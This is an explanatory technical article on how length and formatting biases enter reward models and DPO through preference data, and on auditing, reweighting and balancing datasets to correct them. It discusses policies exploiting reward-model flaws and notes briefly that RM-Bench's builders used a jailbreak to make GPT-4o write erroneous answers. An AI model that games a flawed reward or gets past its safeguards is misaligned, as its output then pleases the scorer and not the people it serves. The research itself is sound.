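# Reweighting and rebalancing preference data to separate surface features from preference labels

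## How surface features get into a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number estimating how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. The reward model learns from comparisons in which annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The dataset records which response they picked but not why. If the preferred response also tends to be longer or to have more headers and bullet points, the reward model can learn to give higher scores for length and formatting, and a chatbot trained on those scores starts to write long, heavily formatted answers.

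Surface features are properties of a response that a program can measure without judging the content, such as word count, bullet points and headers. A surface feature is spurious when it predicts the annotators' choice in the data but does not make a response better. Researchers have tried to keep reward models from learning spurious features by redesigning the model or by penalising length during training. Other methods change only the dataset. They remove some comparisons or give some more weight than others, then train an ordinary reward model on the result.

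For mathematics and code, developers can often do without a learned reward model, since a program can check the final answer or run unit tests. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) points out that simple rules often fail to capture more complex human preferences. Developers therefore still use learned reward models for other tasks. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained theirs on 26 million curated comparisons, using only the Bradley-Terry objective, which dates from 1952.

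### From a preference pair to a loss

A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with two responses, one labelled chosen ($y_c$) and the other rejected ($y_r$). The label may come from a paid annotator, from upvotes on a forum or from another language model. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians devised for ranking things from paired comparisons, turns two reward scores into a probability that the first response wins:

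$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices in the dataset become as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

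*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports a public reward model's scores for three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct explanation, which presents the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, got 4.48. A copy that wrongly used the term "entanglement" instead got 4.47. A third version kept the error, added a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and got 4.66.

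Suppose the correct explanation and the longer wrong one formed a training pair. The difference in scores is 4.48 − 4.66 = −0.18, so the model gives the correct explanation a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.18) ≈ 0.455 of winning, and the loss is −log 0.455 ≈ 0.79. The loss would be 0.69 if the scores were equal and 0.13 if the correct explanation led by two points. The loss falls fastest, as the correct explanation's lead increases, where the model is most wrong. The size of its slope with respect to the score difference is 1 minus the probability of the correct explanation winning, which is 0.545 for this pair and would be 0.119 at a lead of two points.

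The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so anything the responses share cancels out and the model learns from every way in which they differ. Any change that widens the gap in favor of the preferred response lowers the loss. When the better answer to a physics question is also longer, rewarding length lowers the loss just as well as judging the physics more accurately, and length is much easier to learn.

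### From the reward model to the policy

The policy is the language model that the developer actually wants to improve. In RLHF it generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

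Here π is the policy and π_ref is the model it started from. The second term, a KL divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Within that range, the policy will still learn to produce whatever the reward model scores too highly.

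Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the best policy for a given reward has a known form. Solved for the reward, it reads β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, which leaves a loss in the policy alone:

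$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the reward model's score with a different one. Each training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger update for pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. A skew in the pairs therefore affects a DPO policy directly, and a corrected dataset can in principle be used for both DPO and reward modeling.

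### How a small imbalance becomes a strong dependence

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed early account of the problem in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward models and policies from LLaMA-7B, a small model by today's standards, on three datasets. WebGPT has about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. They took 100,000 pairs from Stack, which contains answers to technical questions on StackExchange, and used upvotes to decide the winner. RLCD has 40,000 pairs in which a language model wrote both responses under different instructions. For example, the instructions for the losing response might include a request to be unhelpful. The label therefore comes from the instructions, not from a reader.

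For each dataset, they computed the longer-wins rate, which is the share of pairs in which the longer response is chosen. For each trained reward model, they computed a length–reward correlation by sampling eight responses to each prompt, correlating length with reward among the eight, and averaging over prompts.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer-wins rate in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
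| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Length–reward correlation | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Policy's average output before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The imbalance in the data is mild. A reward model whose only input was which response was longer would minimize its loss on WebGPT by adding a bonus of log(0.557/0.443) ≈ 0.23 to the longer one, which would lower the average loss from 0.693 to 0.687. Even on RLCD the ideal bonus is only 0.54. But the correlations are strong, and the dataset with the smallest imbalance produced the largest correlation. So the longer-wins rate is a poor predictor of how heavily the trained model will rely on length.

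Part of the explanation is that correlation does not depend on scale. If a reward model has learned a small bonus for length and very little else, that bonus accounts for most of the variation in its scores for eight answers to the same question. WebGPT looks like such a case, since the trained model ranked 61.5% of pairs correctly, less than six percentage points better than always picking the longer response.

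Training dynamics provide evidence that the models had learned little besides length. Singhal and colleagues trained each reward model for five passes over the data and, after every pass but the first, recorded its confidence on each training pair, meaning the chosen score minus the rejected score. Confidence stayed near zero throughout for most pairs. When they grouped the pairs by average confidence, the share in which the longer response was preferred rose steadily with confidence. The longer response had usually won in pairs the model got confidently right, while in the overwhelming majority of pairs it got confidently wrong, the model had scored the longer response higher and annotators had picked the shorter. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

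They infer that the models could not learn a usable signal from most pairs, and that a fairly small set of easy pairs, in which length predicts the preferred response, shaped the scores. That would also explain why a strong correlation remained on RLCD even after they balanced the data by length. The plots alone do not show that the easy pairs cause the bias, since a pair might be easy for some other reason that correlates with length. Larger reward models, with 13 billion parameters, were only marginally more accurate.

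The dependence on length carried over to the policies, whose outputs grew longer on all three datasets. Comparing outputs within 20-token length bands shows how much of the reward gain did not come from added length. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain remained. That figure is unreliable because outputs from before and after training barely overlapped in length, but a second run with a stronger KL penalty still left only 15%. DPO also lengthened outputs, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT and from 203 to 248 on Stack.

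They also dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for getting close to a target length. Simulated annotators (language models standing in for people) preferred the resulting WebGPT policy to the starting model 56% of the time, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. Any preference the simulated annotators have for long answers cannot fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave even longer text but won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD.

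A longer answer can contain more information, so length is not necessarily a spurious feature. Singhal and colleagues allow that it may be a legitimate thing to optimise. The direction of the length bias comes from the data rather than the loss. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, the correlation between length and reward was about −0.3 and PPO did not lengthen the outputs, presumably because a short refusal is usually harmless.

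### Later evidence

Other groups found the same thing with other data. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a reward model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, scored 4,000 outputs with it, and found that rewards rose strongly with length. They treat length as a confounder. It correlates with real quality, partly because annotators tend to favour longer text, so the model can use it as a shortcut. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, still describe the link between reward and length, and the wordy policies that result, as a recurring finding under both RLHF and DPO.

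Features other than length also get into reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork-Reward-Preference, a widely used training set. Where only one of the two responses had list-style structure, annotators had chosen the structured one 65.5% of the time. When responses were rewritten to add structure while keeping the content, preference models picked the structured version in 89.5% of cases. The difference between these figures is weak evidence that the models amplify the preference in their training data, because the natural pairs also differ in content, and human judges liked structure in the rewritten pairs about as much as the reward models did. The average over all five features studied (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness) is better evidence. In the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated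 at −0.12 with human preference and at +0.36 with the reward model's.

More data of the same kind will not remove a model's reliance on a surface feature. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) shows for a simplified version of DPO that this reliance comes from the average difference in the feature between chosen and rejected responses and from the feature's correlation with real quality, neither of which shrinks as the dataset grows.

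Length bias in reward models has changed direction since 2023. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing a wrong answer first with a concise correct one and then with a padded correct one nearly three times as long. All five showed a length bias. The oldest model rewarded padding. Several of the newest, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity, penalised padding and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one.

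### Two ways to measure the bias

The correlation between length and reward is easy to measure, since it needs only a set of prompts and a model to answer them. Computing it within each prompt matters because some questions need longer answers than others. The correlation cannot distinguish a reward model that favors padding from one that favors thoroughness, and it covers only one feature.

RM-Bench avoids this problem by fixing which answer is correct and then varying the style. Liu and colleagues assembled 1,327 prompts: 129 for chat, 228 for code, 529 for mathematics and 441 for safety. For chat, they had GPT-4o write a correct response, then used a jailbreak to make it insert factual errors into a second version. Human annotators checked both. For code and mathematics, they sampled several answers and used unit tests or known solutions to find one right and one wrong. The safety prompts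 pair a proper refusal with a harmful answer, or a helpful answer with a needless refusal.

Every response then exists in three styles. The original is detailed and formatted in Markdown, the markup that produces headers and bullet points. GPT-4o strips the formatting to make a detailed plain-text version, and summarises that to make a concise one. Three styles of the chosen response against three of the rejected give nine pairings, which fall into three splits:

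| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed, plain | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Style favours the correct response on Easy, is matched between the two responses on Normal, and favours the wrong response on Hard. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three. In 2024, the best model overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

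Ordinary training on uncorrected data still gives this result. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on the unmodified Skywork pairs and got 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4%. Accuracy varied widely by type of prompt. In one of their runs, Hard accuracy was 96.7% on harmful prompts that call for a refusal and 17.8% on mathematics. Heavy curation can raise Hard accuracy considerably. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, it ranges from 54.8% for the smallest model to 93.5% for the best.

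Hard accuracy means little without Easy accuracy, because a model biased against length will also do well on Hard. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, one of the models in the 2024 comparison, had this bias and scored 69.4% on Hard, far above the other models, but only 57.5% on Easy.

### Three corrections to the data

If the imbalance is in the pairs, the obvious fix is to change how much each pair counts in the training average, where each normally counts once. Subsampling discards pairs until chosen and rejected responses match on the feature, for instance until the longer response wins half the time. Weighting keeps all the pairs but multiplies each one's loss by a separate weight, so that pairs in which style predicts the wrong label can count for more. Filtering removes pairs whose label could have been predicted from style alone. All three reuse existing responses, whereas the counterfactual augmentation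 of Bharadwaj and colleagues has a language model write new rejected responses that exaggerate the unwanted feature, and adds the resulting pairs to the dataset.

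## Measuring the imbalance and deciding which features to correct

Before anyone can subsample, weight or filter a dataset, they need to know which surface features differ between chosen and rejected responses, and by how much. They can measure this by auditing the pairs with only counting and one small regression, which takes almost no compute compared with training a reward model. Deciding which features to correct is harder, because an audit can show that longer responses are chosen more often but not whether they are better.

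### The audit

The auditor starts with a list of things a program can count, such as words, bullet points, headers, bold phrases, numbered lists and code blocks. For each pair and each feature, the program subtracts the rejected response's count from the chosen response's count. The average of these differences is the feature's mean bias. A mean bias of +40 words could come from a small, steady lead or from a few enormous responses, so the auditor also needs to know how often the response with more of the feature wins. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, write this for a feature $f$ as

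$$\text{Acc}_f = P\big(f(y_c) > f(y_r)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(f(y_c) = f(y_r)\big)$$

This is the accuracy of a rule that always picks the response with more of the feature and picks at random when the two are equal. A value of 0.5 means that the feature, taken alone, carries no information about the label. Ties can hide a strong effect. If only 10% of pairs have a table in just one response, and that response wins in 80% of those pairs, the formula gives 0.08 + 0.45 = 0.53. The share of pairs that differ is therefore worth recording separately from the win rate among them.

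*BA-DPO* (2026) examines length and Markdown in MultiPref, a corpus in which several annotators judge each comparison. It counts a response as longer if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner. In the 58.7% of judgements that involve a longer response, that response wins 73% of the time, or odds of 2.7 to 1. Responses with Markdown beat responses without it at the same odds, but only 26.4% of judgements involve that contrast. After DPO on this corpus, the policy's outputs grew by 96 tokens, while the increase in formatting was too small to distinguish from noise. This may be partly because length contrasts are more than twice as common as Markdown contrasts in the training data.

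The next step is to sort the pairs into bins by the size of the difference and compute a win rate in each, since a feature's effect may not be linear and a single correlation would miss a change in direction. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 answer the same questions at five lengths and also judge those answers against a fixed set averaging 364 words. Answers of under 200 words won 20.7% of the time. The win rate rose to 71.2% at 600 to 800 words, then fell to 67.0% at 800 to 1,000.

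Features also travel together, and for that the auditor needs a logistic regression on all the differences at once. Call the two responses A and B, in random order, and let $d_j$ be A's count of feature $j$ minus B's, divided by its standard deviation:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2 + \dots + \beta_k d_k)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a weighted sum of style counts as the reward, so the auditor is in effect training a reward model using only style features. Each coefficient gives the change in the log-odds of winning when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. The accuracy on held-out prompts shows how well style alone predicts the preference labels.

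The regression can also include content, if it can be measured. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) uses a term for unique content, the proportion of one response that the other does not cover, as estimated by a program that compares meanings. Adding this term brings the length coefficient closer to the effect of words that add no content.

### A worked example

Take an invented set of 1,000 pairs in which exactly one response has bullet points.

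| Length of the bulleted response | Pairs | Bulleted response wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer than the other | 600 | 420 | 70% |
| About the same | 250 | 125 | 50% |
| Much shorter | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 590 | 59% |

The bulleted response wins 590 of the 1,000 comparisons in the bottom row, far too many to be luck, but only because it is usually the longer one. It wins exactly half the time when the two responses are about equally long, and if their lengths differ, the longer one wins 70% of the time, whichever of them has the bullets. The bottom row alone would therefore wrongly suggest that annotators like bullet points.

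The regression gives the same answer. With bullets as the only feature, the coefficient is log(590/410) ≈ 0.36. Adding length, coded as 1, 0 or −1, reduces the bullet coefficient to zero, and the length coefficient is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The regression is also more precise. The 250 matched pairs in the middle row put the bulleted win rate between 44% and 56%, and the regression narrows that to between 46% and 54% by assuming that length has the same effect whether the bulleted response is the longer or the shorter one.

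Correcting the wrong feature here would do harm. Suppose a developer balances on bullets by discarding 180 randomly selected pairs in which the bulleted response won. The longer response still wins about 65% of the pairs with unequal lengths. Among pairs of similar length, the bulleted response now wins only 41%, so a reward model trained on these data would learn to score bullets lower. If the developer instead balances on length by discarding 300 pairs in which the longer response won, the longer response and the bulleted response each win half the time in the remaining 700.

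### Repeating it by prompt type and source

An imbalance can vanish from the totals and still be there in every part of the data. Curci and colleagues prove this for datasets in which one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones. If the two models use a feature in shares $p_c$ and $p_r$ of their responses, independently of each other, then

$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

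and the same formula holds within each type of prompt. Suppose the first model uses bullets in 60% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its chat answers, and the second does the reverse. With equal numbers of each prompt, both models use bullets 40% of the time and the overall figure is 0.5, which looks perfectly clean. Within mathematics it is 0.7, and within chat it is 0.7 in the other direction. A reward model reads the prompt, so it can learn both shortcuts.

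Something similar happens in real data. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) finds almost no overall length difference between chosen and rejected responses in a set of preferences written for different personas, but the chosen responses for the "AI professor" persona are markedly longer. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset may be another case. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found that its chosen responses were only 2.87 words longer on average. The dataset mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and Singhal and colleagues' harmlessness model had learned to prefer shorter answers, so opposite length preferences in the two kinds of judgement could be cancelling out.

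The relationship between length and preference also varies by dataset. According to *RLHF Workflow* (2024), chosen responses in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, average 279.5 tokens, against 211.1 for rejected ones. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, rejected responses are longer, at 74.6 tokens against 70.4. *Data Checklist* (2024) reports that length predicts the label better in SHP, which comes from Reddit, than in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, though in neither does it predict preferences as well as the full text does.

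A source may also have a quirk that is missing from the feature list. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that in one collection of code pairs, the two responses often differ only in whether the code has inline comments. A feature list written for chat would miss that, so it helps to read a few dozen pairs from each source before choosing the features.

The audit also needs repeating after any other filtering. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) examines a pool of about 155,000 human-labelled pairs in which the shorter response is chosen 40.3% of the time. It applies several selection methods that estimate how much each training pair helps on a target task and keep the most useful pairs. When one of these methods, TracIn, kept the top 10%, the shorter response was chosen in 80.6% of the pairs. The figure was 57.2% for influence functions, a related method,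 and 39.9% for random selection. These percentages describe the selected data, and a model trained on that data might depend on length less than they suggest. Still, a developer who audited only the original pool would correct for a bias toward longer responses, even though the pairs selected by TracIn or influence functions favour shorter ones.

### What audits have found

In the broadest survey, Hu and colleagues compared 14 widely used public preference datasets and found that chosen responses are generally longer than rejected ones. They also scored concise, ordinary and detailed GPT-4 answers with ten public reward models. The average scores were 1.16, 3.23 and 4.09 respectively, and all ten models scored detailed answers highest and concise answers lowest. The 14 datasets are not all independent, since two are cleaned versions of UltraFeedback and at least one pools other preference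 datasets. Hu and colleagues interpret the pattern as a bias in human labelling, although UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4.

In an October 2026 audit, Curci and colleagues examined delta learning, a cheaper way to make preference data. Developers usually collect responses from many models and have a language model judge them. In delta learning, a large and a small model from the same family answer every prompt, and the larger model's response automatically counts as chosen, so no judge is needed. The researchers took the prompts from an existing judged dataset and generated new responses with five such pairs of models.

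| Chosen / rejected | Longer-wins rate | Median length lead, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset (many models, with a judge) | 55.3% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B / 0.6B | 81.7% | 510 |
| Qwen3 32B / 0.6B | 81.5% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B / 9B | 87.0% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B / 1B | 47.7% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B / 1B | 43.8% | −8 |

Someone who checked only length would reject the Qwen and Gemma data and accept both OLMo sets, but DPO on the OLMo sets also worked poorly. Across seven benchmarks, one small Qwen model gained an average of 3.2 percentage points from the original data, compared with 0.8 and 1.3 points from the two OLMo sets.

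To look for other differences, the researchers reduced answers to school mathematics problems to 11 style features, excluding length. These included bold text, bullet points, numbered lists, a boxed final answer and the row of hash marks that some models put before the answer. They trained a logistic regression on these features to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones, then tested it on unseen prompts. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one, which is 50% for guessing. The AUROC was 83% on data from one of the OLMo pairs and 100% on data from another pair of models, which they picked to show how extreme the problem can get.

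This is close to a worst case because the label records which model wrote the response, so a classifier can predict the label by recognising the model's habits. In mixed datasets labelled by a judge, preferred and rejected responses should be much harder to separate. The researchers did not remove the style differences and retrain, so the evidence linking those differences to poor benchmark results is indirect. They argue that if the task required a marker such as the hash marks, both responses would contain it, and it would not distinguish them. That holds only if both models follow formatting instructions equally well. If the larger model follows them more reliably, part of the "style" signal is a real difference in quality.

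### When length is a merit

The same doubt applies to length. Hu and colleagues split the quality of a response into desirability (such as correctness and consistency) and information mass (the amount of information it contains). GPT-4 preferred an original answer to the same answer pasted three times, which is much longer but adds no information. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. But answers that GPT-4 wrote when told to be comprehensive beat its ordinary answers, and 25 human evaluators preferred the detailed version 61.6% of the time. This suggests that readers want more information, which makes answers longer. *WorldPM* (2025) interprets StackExchange votes in a similar way. Longer replies there get somewhat more upvotes, presumably because their writers put in more effort.

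Other evidence suggests that the extra length is padding. In comparisons of answers to clinical cases, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) finds that winning responses are consistently longer, although preference goes slightly against the qualities that matter for safety. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tests directly whether labels that seem to follow length are mistakes. The researchers used influence functions to pick the 100 pairs in Anthropic's data whose labels looked most length-driven, and asked people to judge them again. The researchers counted 47 of these labels as wrong, against 13 in a random 100. That is a high error rate, but they did not count the other 53 as wrong, even though those labels were also among the most suspicious.

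*JudgmentBench* tries to put a number on each part. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared outputs of known quality, and the better output was almost always the longer one. They preferred the excellent output to the intermediate one 74.4% of the time. The researchers then regenerated the weaker output until it was longer than the excellent one, and the same annotators now chose the excellent output only 42.8% of the time. If length helps the excellent output by $L$ points in the first round and hurts it by as much in the second, while its other qualities are worth $Q$ points in both, then

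$$50 + Q + L = 74.4, \qquad 50 + Q - L = 42.8$$

which gives $L = 15.8$ and $Q = 8.6$. About two thirds of the excellent output's advantage went with its length. That is an upper limit on bias rather than an estimate of it, since the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis.

A correlation of zero between length and reward may be the wrong target. Suppose quality $q$ and length $\ell$ each have a standard deviation of one, and their correlation is 0.3 because thorough answers tend to be both better and longer. A perfect reward model, $r = q$, will then also have a correlation of 0.3 with length. The simplest way to bring that to zero is to subtract $0.3\,\ell$, giving $r = q - 0.3\,\ell$. But this model is biased against length, because if two answers are equally good and one is a standard deviation longer, the longer one scores 0.3 lower.

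### What length balancing did on WebGPT

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, aim to show that debiasing methods overcorrect in this way. They distinguish length-sensitive questions, where readers want a full answer (such as a request to "explain like I'm five"), from length-neutral ones, where readers want a short answer (such as what gives garlic its spice).

However, they do not apply that distinction in the experiment. They call a pair length-neutral if the chosen response was shorter and length-sensitive otherwise, regardless of the prompt. A reward model that always picked the longer response would therefore get every length-neutral pair wrong and every length-sensitive pair right, except those with responses of equal length.

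They trained four reward models from Vicuna-7B on WebGPT. The first was trained normally. For the second, they balanced the data so that length differences were symmetric within bins of 10 tokens. The third was ODIN, which trains one output head to absorb length and another to score quality, then discards the length head before reinforcement learning. The fourth was their own adaptive method, ALBM, which adds the length score back in an amount that depends on the prompt.

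| | Accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Errors, shorter response chosen | Errors, longer response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN (two heads) | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM (adaptive) | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Balancing lowered the error rate by 27 percentage points on pairs where the shorter response won, but more than doubled it on pairs where the longer response won, and overall accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Bu and colleagues conclude that balancing suppresses a legitimate preference for length.

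The figures can also be read another way, because WebGPT contains more pairs in which the longer response won, so a bias towards length raises accuracy on a test set drawn from it. Weighting the two kinds of error equally removes that advantage and gives accuracies of 58.2% for ordinary training, 59.2% for balanced data, 57.9% for ODIN and 61.5% for ALBM. Balancing would therefore have gained one percentage point on a test set without the imbalance.

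Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, make the same argument about their own method, which changes the loss rather than the data. On a test set where the longer response was preferred in 58% of pairs, their correction lowered accuracy on those pairs from 80.7% to 73.6%, raised it on the rest from 56.9% to 65.7%, and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. They interpret the drop as the model losing a shortcut, since ranking by length alone would score 100% on the pairs where the longer response was preferred. They also concede that the true correlation between length and human preference may not be zero.

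How much balancing hurt performance also depended on the data Bu and colleagues tested on. Balancing the WebGPT training data lowered the model's score by only 0.1 points on dialogue from Anthropic's dataset (63.4% to 63.3%), but by 6.5 points on StackExchange answers (60.7% to 54.2%). The larger drop would make sense if longer answers on StackExchange tend to reflect more effort.

The policies are stronger evidence of overcorrection. Reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward model raised the average response length from 198 to 261, whereas the reward model trained on balanced data lowered it to 125. When GPT-4o compared the two policies' answers, it preferred the balanced policy's in 25% of cases and the ordinary policy's in 45%. GPT-4o may favour longer answers, but even on prompts where annotators had chosen the shorter response, the balanced policy won 30% and lost 34%. ODIN's policy,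 with an average length of 206, won 30% and lost 22% on those prompts. Some shortening seems to have helped there, but the balanced policy shortened its answers too much.

### Which prompts to exempt

The case for correcting length everywhere depends on holding quality fixed. Fein and colleagues ask only that length make no difference to the reward when correctness is the same, so that wordiness alone never makes a reward model prefer a wrong answer. This standard is hard to dispute for school mathematics, their test case, because padding a correct solution does not make it less correct. But for a question about the causes of a war, correctness is only part of quality, and an answer with 300 more words may cover a cause that the shorter one left out.

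A developer can turn this into a rule by sorting prompts into types before looking at the labels. The order matters because Bu and colleagues' definition would in effect exempt every pair in which the longer response won, and those are the pairs that create the imbalance.

Prompts that ask for a particular length or format should be exempt from correction, because the feature is part of the task. Cai, Zhu and Sun (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, likewise treat following a length instruction as a separate skill from resisting length bias. Prompts that call for a refusal may also need an exemption, since a short, plain answer is often right and reweighting can damage those pairs. Prompts with a checkable answer should get the full correction, unless they ask the model to explain its working.

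Each remaining type of prompt needs a test. The developer can take about a hundred pairs in which the longer response won by a wide margin and a hundred random pairs of the same type, then have new annotators judge both sets for accuracy and coverage while ignoring length. If the annotators overturn the original labels about as often in both sets, the preference for length looks legitimate and that type can be exempt from correction. A gap like the 47 against 13 in Anthropic's data is a reason to correct the preference. With samples of a hundred, a gap of less than about ten points could easily be chance.

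Because one reward model learns from all the pairs, a preference for long answers that it learns from exempt history questions can spread to mathematics. The correlation between length and reward in the retrained model therefore has to be measured separately on exempt and corrected prompts.

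## What balancing a dataset can and cannot remove

A developer who corrects for length has to decide what counts as balanced. Under the obvious definition, in which the longer response wins half the time, a dataset can still train a reward model to penalise length, even if every label is correct. This can happen when the longer response tends to win the easy comparisons and the shorter one the close ones. Moya and colleagues provide the theory needed to work out which kinds of balance prevent it.

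### Mean bias and leakage

The theory describes each response by a list of numerical features. Core features determine how good the response is, and spurious features do not. Moya and colleagues assume that changing only the spurious features would never change which response people prefer, and that the model's score is a weighted sum of all the features. DPO then becomes a logistic regression on the feature differences between chosen and rejected responses, much like the one in the audit, and ordinary reward modelling is a special case of it.

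Take the simplest version, with quality as the only core feature and length as the only spurious one. Let $d_q$ and $d_\ell$ be the chosen response's lead in quality and in length, and let $w_q$ and $w_\ell$ be the weights that the reward model learns. Five averages over the dataset matter:

$$\mu_q = \mathbb{E}[d_q], \quad \mu_\ell = \mathbb{E}[d_\ell], \quad S_{qq} = \mathbb{E}[d_q^2], \quad S_{\ell\ell} = \mathbb{E}[d_\ell^2], \quad S_{q\ell} = \mathbb{E}[d_q d_\ell]$$

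The mean bias is $\mu_\ell$. The three $S$ terms make up the second-moment matrix, which measures how large the differences are and how they vary together. When the mean bias is zero, $S_{q\ell}$ is positive if the chosen response's lead in length tends to increase with its lead in quality.

At the start of training both weights are zero and every pair pulls equally hard, so the first step moves the length weight in proportion to $\mu_\ell$. To find where training ends, Moya and colleagues replace the sigmoid with the straight line $\tfrac12 + t/4$. The error is below 0.02 for score differences up to 1 and below 0.12 for differences up to 2. Setting the gradient to zero then gives two linear equations:

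$$S_{qq}\,w_q + S_{q\ell}\,w_\ell = 2\mu_q, \qquad S_{q\ell}\,w_q + S_{\ell\ell}\,w_\ell = 2\mu_\ell$$

Solving them for the length weight gives

$$w_\ell = \frac{2\,(S_{qq}\,\mu_\ell - S_{q\ell}\,\mu_q)}{S_{qq}S_{\ell\ell} - S_{q\ell}^2}$$

The term $S_{qq}\,\mu_\ell$ is the contribution of mean bias, and $-S_{q\ell}\,\mu_q$ is leakage, which arises because length differences correlate with quality differences. Leakage can give length a nonzero weight even when the mean bias is zero. Its minus sign matters for balancing because, in data where better answers tend to be longer, mean bias pushes the length weight up and leakage pushes it down.

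The formula does not depend on the number of pairs, so more data of the same kind does not help. Moya and colleagues checked this by training a small neural network and testing it on data that reversed the spurious correlation. Its accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000.

A nonzero length weight does little damage as long as length predicts quality as it did in the training data. Reinforcement learning is likely to break that correlation, because a policy can add words without adding anything useful.

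### When length gets no weight

Moya and colleagues prove that the length weight is "generically" nonzero if length has any mean bias or any correlation with quality. The exception is exact cancellation, which they treat as a coincidence that almost never occurs. In the two-feature case, exact cancellation means $\mu_\ell/\mu_q = S_{q\ell}/S_{qq}$.

If annotators choose by quality alone, with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and the reward model can measure quality perfectly, then logistic regression with enough data recovers the annotators' rule. That rule gives length zero weight, however strongly length and quality correlate. Longer responses still win more than half the time in such data because they are usually better, but the model's quality term accounts for exactly those extra wins.

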